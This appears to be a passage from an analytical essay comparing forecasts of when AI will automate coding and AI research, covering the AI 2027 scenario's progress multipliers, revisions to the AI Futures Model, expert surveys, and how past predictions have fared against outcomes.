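The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, based mainly on METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

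The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel included AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The panel assumed that the milestone would arrive this century.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
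| Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research and development | End of 2028 | Just under 30% |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None (a target) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 50% |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 50% |
| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2030 | 60% |
| Expert panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Median answer |
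| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 | Median answer |

### The multipliers in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of what might follow automated coding is *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues about a fictional American company. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything people can, though their median dates were somewhat later.

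The scenario gives each stage a multiplier, which is how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI the company makes in one week with it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and successive models raise it to 2 and then 3 by January 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate the later ones:

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
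|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Without AI, people would take about four years to reach the next stage. At five times the pace, it would take about ten months, and at 25 times, about two months. The pace increases during this period, and the simulation gives a median of about four months.

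By these central estimates, the company does about 118 years' worth of human research in nine months. To someone who saw only the first and last models, that would look like an enormous jump. The estimates are mostly judgement. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long people working alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

### How the dates have moved

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. Under central assumptions, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Because both models forecast the same event, the revision shows how much the date can depend on the argument's third and fourth premises.

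About two of the five years came from giving early automation a smaller effect on research. The old model left out diminishing returns and, partly because of a bug, included large speed-ups from systems well short of a superhuman coder. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments need. Expecting slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons.

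The new model also gives a lower probability that an intelligence explosion would sustain itself. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. In the new one, if only AI's research taste improves after full automation, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the central case, though doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. Growing compute would make progress faster than this.

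By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in response to new results, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

The August update added a simpler method based on programmers' uplift from AI. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months until total uplift reaches 20, his threshold for the automated coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Starting instead from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, gives early 2027. Kokotajlo's lower estimate of today's uplift also draws on METR's study of developers and on Greenblatt's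 estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. He chose a longer doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly. Methods based on revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date, which he found reassuring, though he had picked the assumptions for all three.

### Different events and different premises

The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

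The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is broad, but that explains only part of why its panel's dates are so late. Kokotajlo also forecasts an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding, and in August his median for it was less than two and a half years away. He expects automated research to supply the missing abilities quickly. Someone who thinks that ideas get harder to find too fast for this to happen, or that experiments and chips limit the pace of research, could agree with him about coding and still expect the broader milestone decades later. We can't tell from the panel's median dates whether its members reasoned this way.

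Clark and Greenblatt instead disagree about the first premise, professional competence. One gives twice the probability that the other does, but their events and dates are almost the same, so neither wording nor what happens after full automation can explain the gap. Greenblatt thinks that AI's taste and judgement are improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, and that at the current rate AI is probably at least several years from matching the best human researchers' taste. Clark thinks AI may need little of that kind of creativity to automate its own development.

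Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar division when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same route, from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven raised compute as a possible limit and five raised data. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

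People inside the companies may know more, because they see how fast unreleased systems improve. But believers are also more likely to join those companies, which have investors to impress. One academic, by contrast, risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through referrals or professional connections, so the sample is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

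### Forecasts against outcomes

*AI 2027* correctly predicted much of what happened, but its timeline has been too fast overall. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the August update raised this to between 70% and 90%. The group was grading its own work, though it published the individual predictions and results.

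The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a separate survey, in which the forecast was also too high. Respondents expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Revenue forecasts were too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while the surveyed forecasters expected about half of what the leading companies earned together.

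The scenario predicted that China's government would start to centralize the country's AI research around one company in mid-2026, which the August update counts as a miss. Its forecast of a gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was more accurate, as a later analysis put the gap at four months. The scenario also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the lead was at most two months.

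The scenario's most relevant milestone for 2026 is for AI progress to be 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In August, the AI Futures Project thought the speedup was well behind schedule. METR then estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled by October, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the scenario.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the multiplier covers only algorithmic progress and compares it with what the company would achieve today without AI. Genewein and colleagues' industry figures and METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration allow a rough conversion. If hardware and spending contribute as much as before, a doubling of overall progress implies a multiplier of about 2.2, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies about 1.5 to 2.9. The scenario's figure is well within that range, so the scenario may be roughly on schedule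 by this measure.

Greenblatt's expected speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026 looks too low. The central estimates give a factor of about 1.7, even excluding the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes. But his forecast could be closer than that suggests. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

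Greenblatt also underestimated how well agents would do on large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected agents' time horizons on such work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are around 20 times as long.

Simple extrapolations of METR's time horizon have done fairly well on METR's own tasks. One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed assumed a doubling every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away, which points to spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached about one 40-hour work week earlier, in September 2026. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra thought it reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. At the recent rate of growth, the horizon would reach that length around the end of January 2027.

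Forecasts with steeper curves look less accurate. A central version of *AI 2027*'s original forecasting model predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks 80% of the time. In April, Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks at that success rate. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 20 hours by December.

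The errors are largest for real work, so a forecast can be accurate about a benchmark but far off about the work that benchmark is meant to represent. Naam estimates that the original scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of research tasks that AI can reliably complete inside companies. At OpenAI, that length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict.

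OpenAI met its "research intern" goal on time, but it set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. Kahn reports that high-level planning is still a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. The automated researcher due in 2028 would have to do much more of that planning, so success with the intern is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the later target. The next announcement would be more informative if outsiders judged the result and the required success rate were fixed in advance.

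Older forecasts erred in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was far too early. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Other forecasts aren't due yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves that prediction open. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Greenblatt expects that to be clearly wrong by the middle of the year, as he writes in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

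### Why a good record on trends says little about a jump

Many of the successful predictions continued trends that were already visible. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation of compute, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027, its events depend on AI speeding up AI research, which its authors considered much less predictable. They thought progress from a capable research engineer to superhuman ability at everything could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they described.

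Under the growth model, a forecast's early accuracy can be weak evidence that it will stay accurate. Suppose two forecasters agree that, after full automation, software efficiency will first double in six months, but one puts the returns to research at 0.7 and the other at 1.2. After a year, the first expects a gain of about 3.5-fold and the second about 4.5-fold, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. After three years, the first expects a gain of about 18-fold and the second about 1,800-fold.

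A forecast of a real discontinuity is even harder to test in advance. Someone who expects a breakthrough in 2028 and someone who expects none can make the same predictions for 2026 and 2027, and so get the same scores until 2028.

Kokotajlo has an unusually good forecasting record. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated models that reason in writing, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors on the scenario, calls the essay garbled in places but basically reasonable as a history of the next four years. This record is a good reason to take his dates seriously. But he wrote in December 2025 that he trusted his group's model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates, and that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the model's parameters. Until the August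 update, for example, the model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, an omission that even a perfect record on benchmark scores would not have exposed. Correcting it made very fast takeoffs less likely.
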